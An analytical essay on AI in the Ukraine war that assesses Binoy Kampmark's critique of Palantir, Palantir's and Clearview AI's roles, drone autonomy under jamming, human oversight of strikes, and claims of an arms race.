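# Binoy Kampmark on AI, drones and Palantir in the Ukraine war

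## Who Binoy Kampmark is and what he argues about Ukraine

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies came to depend on drones. Both also began to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through video, pick out possible targets and guide some drones through the last part of an attack. Private companies supplied software for this work. Two American firms, Palantir and Clearview AI, drew particular attention. Palantir sells programs that combine data from many sources, and Clearview AI sells facial recognition. Writers on the war often call Ukraine a testing ground, where companies and armies try out and improve new technology in combat. Some also fear an arms race in autonomy, in which rival states each give their weapons more independence because the others are doing so.

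Binoy Kampmark is an Australian academic and commentator on war, diplomacy and law. RMIT University's staff profile, *Binoy Kampmark*, describes him as a senior lecturer in its School of Global, Urban and Social Studies who teaches legal and dispute studies. He was previously a Commonwealth Scholar at Selwyn College, Cambridge, according to an author note from the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2022). His academic work covers armed conflict, refugees, terrorism and "rogue" states, and in 2007 he won a prize for an article in the *Journal of Refugee Studies*. He also writes often for general readers in The Conversation, Eureka Street, CounterPunch and Scoop, and RMIT named him its academic media star four years running. His profile does not list AI or weapons technology among his research interests, so he writes about Palantir as a commentator on war and law.

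### *Amoral Compass*

Kampmark discusses Palantir's part in the Ukraine war in *Amoral Compass*, an essay in the New Zealand news site Scoop. The essay is undated, but the events in it suggest December 2023. He was responding to Palantir's good year on the stock market in 2023, after its share price had at one point fallen by as much as 87 per cent. He objected that financial analysts were treating the company as an investment while ignoring what its products do.

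Kampmark devotes only a few paragraphs to Ukraine. He reports that in April 2023 Palantir's British arm announced a partnership with Ukraine's Prosecutor General, whose investigators would use the company's software to share and process data on more than 78,000 registered war crimes. He also quotes the company's statement that it was "already helping Ukraine militarily" and supporting the resettlement of refugees in Britain, Poland and Lithuania, but he gives no detail of the military help.

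The rest of the essay is about Palantir's other clients. When Google gave up Project Maven, a US Defense Department program to train AI to recognise objects and people in drone footage, Palantir offered its services. It sold US immigration authorities software that human rights groups linked to raids, detentions and family separations. NHS England, the English health service, awarded Palantir a £330 million contract, and hundreds of health workers protested outside the company's London headquarters, many of them because of its work for Israel. Palantir continued to declare its support for Israel during the war in Gaza.

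Kampmark's piece draws on Palantir's announcements and a letter to its shareholders, remarks by its chief executive Alex Karp, a 2020 Amnesty International report, and other people's articles, and he did no reporting of his own for it. One of those articles is by Bruno Maçães, a former Portuguese minister who visited Palantir's London office and wrote in *Time* that someone "prosecutes" (attacks) a target no more than two or three minutes after the algorithms begin looking for it.

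### The steps of the argument

The essay is a polemic, heavy with mockery, and Kampmark does not lay out his premises. Put in order, the part that bears on Ukraine comes to this:

1. Palantir sells police forces, armies, aid organisations and companies the means to combine and track data. (Reported fact.)
2. In Ukraine it works for war-crimes prosecutors and also, by its own statement, for the military effort. (Reported fact.)
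3. Karp presents this work as moral: software, in his account, comes out of a legal and moral order and helps to defend it. He has also stated that the company's core mission was always to make the West, and America above all, as strong as possible. (Reported fact.)
4. Karp therefore confuses his company's enrichment and America's power with peace and security, and his moral language about Ukraine deserves no credit. (Inference.)
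5. The same company serves deportations, predictive policing and the war in Gaza, and it describes killing in words that hide what killing is. Its record is "well washed in blood". (Moral judgment, resting on reported contracts.)
6. The public should answer with a global protest movement, and shareholders should sell. (Remedy.)

The facts about Ukraine come from Palantir itself. They are good evidence that the company took part in the war, but not of what it did there. Kampmark's inference about Karp is weak. A company may want profit and American dominance and still help prosecutors sort tens of thousands of case files, and Kampmark gives no evidence about whether the prosecutions went better or worse as a result. Karp's two statements also don't conflict, because someone who believes that Western strength keeps the peace will think that helping Ukraine follows from that belief.

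Kampmark answers this, so far as he does, by pointing to Palantir's other contracts. If the software defends a moral order, it is hard to explain why the company so readily sells it for purposes that human rights groups condemn. That counts against Karp's general claim, but it has much less bearing on whether a country under invasion should have accepted the software, a question Kampmark never addresses.

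Kampmark dismisses Maçães as a visitor who had received "the appropriate indoctrination", yet Maçães's two or three minutes is the essay's only concrete figure for how fast the targeting software works. The figure comes from a demonstration at Palantir's own office, so it is best read as what the company wanted a guest to see. Kampmark objects mainly to the vocabulary, and his objection would hold even if the software took much longer.

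Kampmark's Scoop essay does not discuss Clearview AI, Ukraine's drones, the country's use as a testing ground or an arms race. It mentions drones only in connection with Project Maven, an American program. His remedy targets one company's reputation and share price, and he does not propose a treaty or a law on weapons. Kampmark publishes often and may well have written more about the war elsewhere, but this essay alone is not enough to attribute those wider arguments to him or to tell whether his view later changed.

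### Ukraine as a testing ground

Other writers do make the testing-ground argument, starting from how the war is fought. The Ploughshares Monitor, in *Ukraine's battle-tested tech* (2024), described a game of cat and mouse in which one side fields a new system, the other finds a countermeasure, and the countermeasure forces the next invention. It said Ukraine has tried everything from cheap drones to advanced computer vision. The magazine added that Ukraine's side of the contest is better documented than Russia's, so anyone judging the contest has to rely mostly on one army's experiments.

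Palantir's executives describe the war in nearly the same terms. Louis Mosley, who heads the company in Britain, called Ukraine "the R&D lab for AI in a military context" in a Bloomberg interview that Scroll.media reported in *Ukraine has been the R&D lab for AI in a military context*. He said that a shortage of weapons forces Ukraine to keep inventing, and that engineers cannot know whether a tool works until soldiers have used it in battle. He compared the moment to the mass production of radar in the Second World War. Mosley sells the product, so the remark is partly advertising, but it shows that people in the industry, and not only its opponents, call Ukraine a laboratory.

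Ukraine willingly became a testing ground for the companies' weapons. In July 2025 it opened Test in Ukraine, a scheme that invited foreign arms makers to try their products in combat, as Autonomy Global reported in *Ukraine War Becomes Live Test Bed for AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons*. A government fighting for survival has an obvious reason to want new weapons early, even if they are unfinished.

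The critics and the companies, then, disagree less about the description than about what should follow from it. Bergengruen (2024), in *Tech Companies Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, a *Time* article about companies including Palantir and Clearview AI, asked when and how armies should use invasive technology in wartime. Gordon (2026) went further in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, published in *The Intercept*, and argued that because AI-guided drones are already being used and tested in real wars, people need to act to restrain them.

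The ethics of testing weapons in Ukraine depend largely on whose consent counts. Ukraine's government has consented. The soldiers and civilians within reach of an untried weapon have not, although the same is true of the artillery shells and mines that were there before it. A test can also show less than the word suggests. A drone that gets through has beaten the defences on one stretch of front in one month, and the result may not hold for long if the game of cat and mouse goes as the Ploughshares Monitor described it. Software improved in Ukraine can also outlast the war, and the company can sell it to other buyers, who may not be facing an invasion. Kampmark's list of Palantir's clients gives an idea of who those buyers might be, though it does little to show that Ukraine was wrong to use the software.

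The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raises a less personal version of Kampmark's worry about motive. Its researchers pointed out that Palantir's platforms grew out of a business model that puts speed, flexibility and investors' returns ahead of any state's security needs, rather than out of a military tender. Armies now rely on digital infrastructure that such firms run and sometimes dominate, a shift that governments encouraged by outsourcing and deregulating. This concern applies whatever Karp's character, because even a company with admirable intentions would leave an army dependent on decisions made elsewhere. A shareholder revolt of the sort Kampmark wants would not end that dependence.

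The word "AI" also needs care, because it covers both a program that sorts video for an officer and a drone that picks its own targets, and most objections to one don't apply to the other. *Time* declared the "first AI war" in February 2024. Such labels reflect how the people who use them see a conflict, but they invite unfounded assumptions about the underlying technology, according to an essay from the Annenberg School for Communication. That warning applies to both Mosley's talk of a laboratory and his critics' alarm.

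### One strike, and who does each part

The difference is easiest to see in a single attack. Suppose an armoured vehicle stands under trees a few kilometres behind the front. Someone or something has to find it, identify it as the enemy's, choose to attack it, bring a drone to it and hit it.

| Step | Piloted drone | Semi-autonomous drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A person watching video | A person, often with software that flags shapes | Software, within an area that a person has set |
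| Identifying | A person | Software suggests, a person confirms | Software |
| Choosing | A person | A person | Software |
| Approaching | A pilot, over a radio link | A pilot at first, then onboard software | Software |
| Hitting | A pilot | Onboard software | Software |

The operator of a piloted drone sees through its camera and steers it by radio all the way to the target. Jamming, which blocks the radio or satellite signals that a drone depends on, can cut the radio link just before impact, and the drone is then likely to miss.

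A semi-autonomous drone does some of the steps itself while a person still chooses what to attack. The important example in Ukraine is last-mile guidance, in which the operator marks a vehicle on the screen and onboard software steers the drone over the final stretch, even if the link is lost. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, explains in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukrainian firms sell recognition, navigation and the final approach as separate modules. Each module is a compact chip with its software and sometimes a camera, and can be fitted to small drones, long-range drones or a gun turret on a ground vehicle. A drone can therefore gain autonomy one function at a time, and a new module can move it towards the next column of the table without much change to the aircraft.

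An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People still decide whether to launch it, where it operates and for how long, but no one approves each target. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the quadcopters flew towards the front and then switched into a mode called "Terminator", but adds the caution "if accurate".

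That was apparently an exception. The analyst Samuel Bendett told International Policy Digest that both sides made limited, small-scale use of AI-enabled drones, with people overseeing the decision to engage. This is usually called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. In ethical debates the phrase stands for the principle that machines should not decide whom to kill. An analyst who spoke to GZERO Media for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* gave a more practical reason for it in Ukraine, calling it a safety measure because recognition software had sometimes misclassified objects. The same analyst knew of no Ukrainian law that required it. The government had issued only a non-binding white paper, and its stated aim was to avoid limiting military AI.

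If the reason for keeping a human operator is that the software makes mistakes, this safeguard will look less necessary as the software improves, and armies have strong reasons to drop it. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War listed what Russia and Ukraine both hope to gain from automation: fewer operators, resistance to jamming, better identification of targets and faster decisions. Someone who holds the ethical principle would keep the operator even if the software made fewer errors.

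Human approval can also lose its value even when it is still formally required. With last-mile guidance, a person approves the attack but cannot call it off once the link to the drone is lost, no matter who or what comes into view. Earlier in the sequence, an officer may have a few minutes or less to accept a target that software has already found and identified. Whether the officer is really making the decision depends on what the screen shows and how practical it is to refuse.

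## Palantir and Clearview AI in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv in early June 2022. He was the first head of a major Western company to meet Zelensky since the invasion, according to *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024). Karp offered to open an office in the capital and to supply Palantir's software for Ukraine's defence, and the company charged nothing for it. By early 2024, more than half a dozen government agencies were using the software, and a local team of fewer than a dozen people was working with them. By then, partner countries had put tens of millions of dollars towards Palantir's costs.

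### How Palantir's software works

Palantir's software puts reports from different sources on one map. An army at war collects more reports than its officers can read. A satellite, a drone crew and a resident with a phone may all detect the same column of vehicles, but their reports arrive in different formats, on systems that often cannot exchange data.

Ukrainian officials learned to use a Palantir tool called MetaConstellation, which draws on commercial satellites. The user asks about a place, and the software works out which satellites can photograph it and directs them there, as Croft (2025) explains in *The Datafication of War*, a briefing for the campaign group Drone Wars UK. AI models then search the pictures, along with radar images, which show the ground through cloud, and heat readings, which can reveal troops or artillery fire. The software adds classified information from Ukraine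 and its allies and gives officers possible targets and ways to attack them.

Officers still decide whether to pass a position to a commander at the front, order a strike or do nothing, and the software does not fire any weapon. In UNITED24 Media's interview *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, Karp said that people must be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug". But officers choose from what the software shows them. Palantir advertises AI models that run on the satellites and send down only the detections they rate as relevant, so an officer cannot consider a target that the filter has left out. The map may also look more certain than the reports behind it. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) warned in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* that such systems treat social media posts as plain records of fact, although the people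 who wrote them were often frightened, angry or mistaken.

Palantir's share of Ukraine's targeting is uncertain. Karp told Bergengruen that the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", but Bienvenue and colleagues pointed out that outsiders have had little chance to verify this. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, had told a conference in November 2022 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much", though he was talking about Silicon Valley in general. By May 2026 Karp was claiming less, telling UNITED24 Media that "parts of that system are us" and crediting Ukrainians with building a large part of it. His later claim is easier to believe because it gives the company less credit.

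The bolder claim has nevertheless spread, even among Palantir's critics. Croft combines it with Maçães's figure of two or three minutes per target in a single quotation, as if Karp had said both.

Much of Palantir's work in Ukraine is unrelated to targeting. War-crimes prosecutors use its software, as Kampmark mentions, and the Economy Ministry uses it to decide which minefields to clear first. The ministry aims to bring 80 per cent of contaminated land back into use within ten years. The Education Ministry has used the software to track air-raid alerts, power cuts and the time pupils need to reach a shelter.

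### Clearview AI and face matching

Clearview AI arrived earlier than Palantir. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to Ukrainian officials within days of the invasion, offering free access. Bergengruen reports in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* that by the second half of March 2022 he was training 85 police officers over a video link. The Kyiv Independent reported at the time that the company had copied more than 10 billion photographs from the internet, about 2 billion of them from the Russian social network VKontakte. The Russian photographs made the tool valuable because, Ton-That argued, a state may hold fingerprints and DNA records for its own citizens but has no such database of its enemies.

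Face-matching software turns the face in a photograph into a long list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should give similar lists, even if the light or angle differs. The software compares a new photograph's list with those of the pictures in its collection, discards any that differ by more than a set amount and ranks the rest. Clearview's results link to the pages where the pictures first appeared, so a match can give an investigator a name, a home town and a social media profile.

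Ukrainian officials used Clearview AI's facial recognition software at checkpoints to look for infiltrators, and to identify citizens who had lost their papers. The Interior Ministry identified dead Russian soldiers and published their names on a website where relatives could search. By November 2023 the site listed more than 71,000 people. Prosecutors responsible for occupied Crimea identified more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia. They also traced 198 missing Ukrainian children to Russia or Russian-held territory, using family photographs and other images from Russian social media. Ukraine's border guards credited the software with more than 10,000 identifications, according to Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals*.

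In November 2023 Ukrainian officials said they had used Clearview to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, and that over 1,500 people in 18 agencies were using the tool. *Time* repeated these figures in February 2024, so they cover only the first 20 months or so of the war. Clearview counted at least 350,000 searches over that period. That would be up to two identifications for every three searches, a high yield from photographs that were often grainy or showed the dead, especially as some searches concerned Ukrainians. The rate may be this high because officials counted every match the software returned, whether or not anyone later confirmed the name.

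The distinction matters because a search through billions of faces will turn up lookalikes. Assume that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every ten million comparisons. This rate is invented for the example and is not Clearview's. The expected number of false matches is the number of photographs multiplied by the error rate:

| Photographs compared | Expected false matches in one search |
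|---|---|
| 1 (a traveller's own identity photograph) | 0.0000001 |
| 10,000 (a list of wanted people) | 0.001 |
| 2 billion (the VKontakte pictures) | 200 |
| 40 billion (Clearview's collection in late 2023) | 4,000 |

Software that is almost never wrong at a passport desk produces thousands of false matches when it searches the whole collection. Many of the 4,000 pictures would show the same people. If each lookalike appears in five of them, an investigator faces about 800 strangers. Ranking helps when the collection contains a good picture of the right man, because he will probably come near the top. When it contains none, the top result is the wrong man, and the investigator cannot distinguish the two cases from the ranking alone. A stricter cut-off would remove false matches but also true ones, especially for damaged faces.

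Clearview claims an accuracy of 99.85 per cent. The remaining 0.15 per cent cannot be the share of comparisons between strangers that produce a match, because one search would then return 60 million wrong photographs. A buyer would need to know what the figure does measure, and whether the test included faces like those that Ukrainian officials were uploading.

Ton-That advised in March 2022 against using the software as the only source of identification, as Tech Newsday reported in *Ukraine Deploys Clearview AI’s Facial Recognition* (2022). Investigators can check a candidate's age, unit and last known location before they act. The Record, in *At war with facial recognition*, described some 400 investigators who used Clearview to build war-crimes cases and to tell Russian families that their sons had died. If they skipped these checks after a false match, they might name an innocent man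 in a case file or tell a family that a living son was dead.

### The Brave1 Dataroom

In January 2026 Palantir and Brave1, a government-backed body that supports Ukrainian defence technology, created the Dataroom, a secure digital workspace where developers train and test AI models on battlefield data. It started with the army's records of Russian air attacks, especially those by Shahed-type drones, according to Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just moved from the digital ministry to the defence ministry, planned to add other kinds of data later. The immediate aim was to develop better interceptor drones. Ukraine's top commander said that week that Russia could build more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and meant to reach 1,000.

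In Gosselin-Malo's account, Ukrainian companies train the AI, and Palantir is a partner that helped create the place where they do it, though that article's headline could suggest that Palantir trains its own AI on Ukraine's secrets. It is unclear whether Palantir may keep the data or learn anything from it, because public releases give neither the data rights nor the commercial terms, as EconoTimes noted in *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026).

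Accounts also differ on who has access to the workspace. In January the government admitted only Ukrainian companies, because the data was so sensitive. In May UATV reported that Fedorov said international developers had access too. By then more than 100 companies were training over 80 models, according to Reuters (2026). EconoTimes described the companies with access in June as Ukrainian. The government may have opened the workspace to foreigners in the meantime, or officials may have described it loosely. Fedorov wanted foreign companies to use Ukraine's data in some form, and called the exchange "win-win" because they would improve their models and Ukraine would get better weapons sooner.

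### Karp's return and Marichka

Karp met Zelensky in Kyiv again on 12 May 2026. *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (Meduza, 2026) published Fedorov's list, released to mark the visit, of what the cooperation had produced. The list included a system for analysing air attacks, AI tools for processing large volumes of intelligence, and the use of Palantir's technology in planning strikes deep inside Russia. The last item is better evidence of a military role than Karp's old boast, because it came from the customer and named a particular task. But Fedorov was praising a guest, and he gave no measure of how much the software had helped.

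Two months later, on 22 July 2026, the Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces unveiled the military's own planning system, Marichka, as hromadske reported in *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026). Its developers likened it to ChatGPT, but on a closed military network. It is meant for the headquarters of brigades and larger formations, where officers need six to 12 hours to prepare a decision and work through about 20 documents. Marichka would take minutes to gather the information, compare the strength of the two sides, estimate losses and model several courses of action on a map. The commander would make the final choice.

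This has not yet been shown in practice. The institute built the prototype from public information and was still testing it on training data, without classified documents. A shorter planning cycle also has a drawback. Staff officers who spend six hours on the documents learn where the information is incomplete, but a commander who receives finished options in minutes may not.

Ukraine's record with such projects is mixed, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*. The state ordered an earlier headquarters system, Dzvin, in 2016 and froze it in 2021 after disputes over cost, deadlines and ownership. Delta, which shows troops both sides' positions on a shared map, did much better, and most of the armed forces now use it. It grew out of a volunteer reconnaissance unit with an urgent problem to solve. Marichka comes from a research institute,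 and its developers have not disclosed whether it will work with Delta.

### Are the companies using Ukraine as a laboratory?

Croft accuses Palantir of using war zones as laboratories for refining its products. The companies' own statements support much of this. Karp told Bergengruen that there were things the company could do on the battlefield "that we could not do in a domestic context". Palantir says its models improve with each strike. Ton-That said Ukrainian engineers had made Clearview's product "a lot better".

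The companies have also gained customers and respectability. The Ploughshares Monitor argued that Palantir was showing its tools to potential buyers in the West, and that Clearview, which had been under scrutiny in several countries, had perhaps benefited most. An investor in Ukrainian start-ups told Bergengruen that buyers at one European defence conference ignored any product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it.

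The charge leaves out how hard Ukraine worked to become a laboratory. Fedorov told Bergengruen that his "big mission" was to make the country "the world's tech R&D lab". His ministry offered tax breaks and sent trade missions abroad, and by early 2024 it had received more than 1,145 proposals through Brave1. It also became more selective about whom it allowed near the front. One Palantir executive left a meeting in Kyiv with the impression that officials now thought the company was lucky to be there.

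Ukraine's consent meant more in 2026 than in 2022. Fedorov's deputy, Alex Bornyakov, recalled the first months as chaotic, with no process and officials taking whatever help anyone offered. A government in that position can hardly bargain over data or privacy. By 2026, Ukraine had its own software, as well as data that foreign companies wanted, so it could set conditions, though those for Palantir are not public.

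Ukraine's government also cannot consent on behalf of the people in Clearview's photographs, who live all over the world and whom the company never asked. Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom had all found Clearview's practices illegal by late 2023. Tetiana Avdieieva, a human rights lawyer in Kyiv, told Bergengruen that the authorities could one day use the tool against activists, and that officials would not say how long they kept the data. Ukrainian investigators had already used the tool to identify drug dealers, and Fedorov had proposed using it in customs and banking.

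Defenders reply that Ukraine is adding legal safeguards and human rights protections as it uses AI, as The Cairo Review argued in *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*. Avdieieva worries mostly about peacetime, so the safeguards would answer her only if they covered police work after the war. The reasons for identifying a dead soldier or an abducted child do not justify checking customers at a bank.

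Secrecy is easier to justify for military operations. The Insider reported in *General AI* that Fedorov never said directly whether the armed forces use Gotham, Palantir's main military product. Ukrainian military intelligence plans long-range drone raids with a platform called PRISMA, and a pro-war Russian Telegram channel has guessed that it runs on top of Gotham. Kyiv has good reason not to let Russia know. It is harder to see how Russia would gain from knowing who owns a model trained in the Dataroom, and Ukrainians have an interest in knowing.

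The dispute over dependence is about whether Ukraine could manage without its suppliers. Rita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, asked Bergengruen what would happen when a company's goals no longer matched those of the United States. Bienvenue and colleagues pointed out that a software company keeps control of the system it supplies, whereas a maker of artillery shells has no hold on an army after delivery. Politics can also shift, and in November 2026 Palantir's Louis Mosley said that backing Ukraine had become controversial in the United States, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash*.

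Personal ties can complicate matters further, because a minister who expects an offer from a supplier may bargain less hard. When Fedorov resigned as defence minister in 2026, Karp immediately invited him to take part in a joint project. Fedorov chose to stay in Ukraine, and there is no sign that the prospect of such work influenced him in office. Croft notes that in Britain, Palantir hired several defence ministry officials shortly before it won a contract worth up to £240 million without competition.

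Ukraine has made some progress in reducing its dependence. Besides Delta, the defence ministry runs Avengers Labs, where companies can train models on about 5 million labelled images, mostly from Delta, without direct access to sensitive information. Avengers Labs covers a wider range of targets than the Dataroom. Ukraine appears to depend more on Palantir for combining intelligence and planning distant strikes, where Marichka is not ready to replace it.

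Other European states face the same choice with less urgency. Laichter (2026), in *Helsing launches European alternative to Palantir’s military AI*, reports that the German company Helsing launched Clarity on 11 November 2026. Helsing presents it as a European alternative that leaves armies in control of their data and AI models. Less than three weeks later, Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had signed a contract for Palantir's Maven system. Poland is not under invasion and had a European product on offer, so desperation alone does not explain why governments buy from Palantir.

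## Drone autonomy since 2022 and the arms race

Palantir's software can suggest a target, which in Ukraine is often then hit by a small, piloted first-person-view (FPV) drone. By June 2026 the two armies were launching thousands of drones a day at each other, and pilots still flew most of them, according to the Reuters report *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026). Drone autonomy has changed since 2022 mainly in what a drone can do once its pilot loses contact.

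### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

When jamming cuts the radio link, the attack fails unless the drone's software can do the rest of the pilot's work. If the link breaks just before impact, last-mile guidance may be enough, because the software only has to find the chosen vehicle in each new video frame and steer towards it. But in remarks collected by the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near likely targets. Drones then lost contact soon after launch. A drone that loses contact this early also has to find its own way, for instance by comparing the ground below with a stored map, and may have to recognise a target when it arrives.

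Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia. For a study published in the first half of 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, Ukrainian officials, and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees shared the aim of taking soldiers out of direct combat altogether, though no written strategy yet contained it. Autonomous functions also help more modestly by shortening training. A soldier can learn to use them in half an hour to a day, while piloting by hand takes long practice.

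CSIS put the success rate of ordinary drone strikes at about 10 to 20 per cent, and that of strikes with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 per cent. If each attempt uses up one drone, the average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the success rate. A guidance module therefore saves money as long as it costs less than the drone's price multiplied by (new rate ÷ old rate − 1). For a drone costing $500, a round figure chosen for the example, the sums look like this:

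| Success rate without and with the module | Drones per hit | Most the module can cost before it stops saving money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 80% | 10 falls to 1.25 | $3,500 |
| 20% and 70% | 5 falls to 1.4 | $1,250 |
| 20% and 30% | 5 falls to 3.3 | $250 |

The first two rows use the ends of CSIS's ranges and roughly match its finding that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The last row shows how quickly the advantage shrinks if the software performs worse. CSIS's interviewees included manufacturers, who have a reason to quote high rates, and Ukrainian forces counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough.

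Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. From mid-2024 Russia used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot interrupt, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The technology is decades old, and the drones are simple to produce. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies turned to them when their image-recognition software proved unreliable, and that in 2025 Ukraine was racing to match Russia's output.

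### What worked in 2025

The Institute for the Study of War concluded on 2 June 2025, based on combat footage, official statements and press interviews, that neither side had used AI drones at scale. CSIS, relying on people close to the programmes, also found no full autonomy on the battlefield. In 2024 Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The agreement between the Institute and CSIS carries some weight because insiders might be expected to exaggerate and outsiders to miss secret work.

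Accounts differ on how well automated targeting performed. CSIS reported that software could lock on to a target from an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 kilometres in good conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called them "raw" in May 2025. He said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda article, *"Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"*, quotes a more favourable account, in which AI detects a target from a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it at all. The type of aircraft may explain part of the difference. The manufacturer said that guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly further, and that the problems were with quadcopters.

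Russia also had setbacks. In the second half of 2023 it introduced the Lancet-3, an attack drone that can lock on to a target. Footage from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that they said could complete an attack without satellite navigation or a radio link after an operator had chosen the target.

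Both armies were also testing drones meant to be more autonomous. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly chose their own targets and struck without human approval. Russia was said to be launching 30 to 50 of them a day. If that description is right, they were fully autonomous weapons. On the Ukrainian side, a start-up and the minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "mothership" that carries two attack drones up to 300 kilometres and, they said, finds and strikes targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War considered both systems to be still in testing and their actual autonomy unclear.

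### What changed in 2026

Navigation without satellites is now in use, at least by Russia. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She added that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. This doesn't mean the drones over Kyiv did so, and flying to a fixed point in a city is much easier for software than identifying a vehicle under trees. Kryzhanivska also reported that Russia had been sending jet-powered attack drones by day, although they perform better at night, and that analysts thought this was meant to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If they are right, Russia too is using Ukrainian cities as a testing ground.

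Ukraine uses AI widely to search video. Its defence ministry says its systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). "Help to identify" is vague, and the 70 per cent figure doesn't show how often the software is wrong or how many of those targets an attentive soldier would have found anyway.

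The use of ground robots has grown much faster than their autonomy. Ukrainian ground drones completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, including supply runs and evacuations, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Yet Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announced the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot only in December. The mission was a combat test of a navigation system by a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer Tencore. Even if another army had done this earlier, people were presumably driving nearly all of October's robots by remote control. CSIS had noted that soldiers also remotely steered all the robots in a celebrated attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, when dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions without any infantry.

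Officials expect AI to move up the chain of command next. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that he wanted a single system to recommend decisions at every level from frontline units to the high command. If the fighting continues, he expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, as Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. Some of Ukraine's earlier forecasts about drones were premature.

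### Is the war speeding up an arms race?

Hunder writes that the war launched a "technological arms race". Kampmark's Palantir essay does not argue that Russia and Ukraine are racing, and two armies can improve their weapons at the same time without racing each other. The phrase is Hunder's own, but Tsvok came close to it when he said that the side whose system has more data, and interprets it better, will gain the advantage.

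The sequence of events gives the idea some support. Russia introduced the Lancet-3 in 2023. In February 2024 Fedorov said that Ukraine would soon have its own equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with image recognition the next month. Ukraine built Delta, its shared battlefield map, and in 2025 Russian organisations drafted a plan for their own shared system. Ukraine opened protected workspaces, including the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers could train AI on combat records. In October 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced a similar platform, and more than 40 organisations had joined, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media and the number may be inflated, but the ministry evidently wants people to know about the platform.

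Much of this arms race was about getting past jammers. Autonomy was one way to do that, and fibre-optic cable was another, which both armies preferred for a time. CSIS's interviewees named other influences, including the market and China's restrictions on selling drone parts to Ukraine. An army's reasons for wanting autonomy affect how long the race might last. If someone finds a cheap link that jammers can't break, an army that wants autonomy only because its radios fail may lose interest, but one that is short of soldiers will still want it.

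Battlefield data has clearly spread beyond the two countries. In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence released a training dataset with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. It is available to NATO and Ukrainian users, according to Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*. The company listed several uses, including military drones, intelligence work and target recognition. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, put "autonomous targeting drone swarms" in the headline. The dataset comes directly from the war, but it is not itself a weapon, and buyers may use it only to sort video.

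Ukraine made a data agreement with Germany in April 2026 and another with Britain in August. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British companies may train models on Ukraine's combat images inside its protected system, which the data never leaves. Antoniuk reports that a defence site in Britain will use the first British product, which is not a drone, to guard bases against "protestors and hostile actors", and that the authorities are considering later use at airports, prisons and railways. Demonstrators outside a British base may therefore be the first people to notice the results of Ukraine's agreement to share records of Russian tanks and aircraft.

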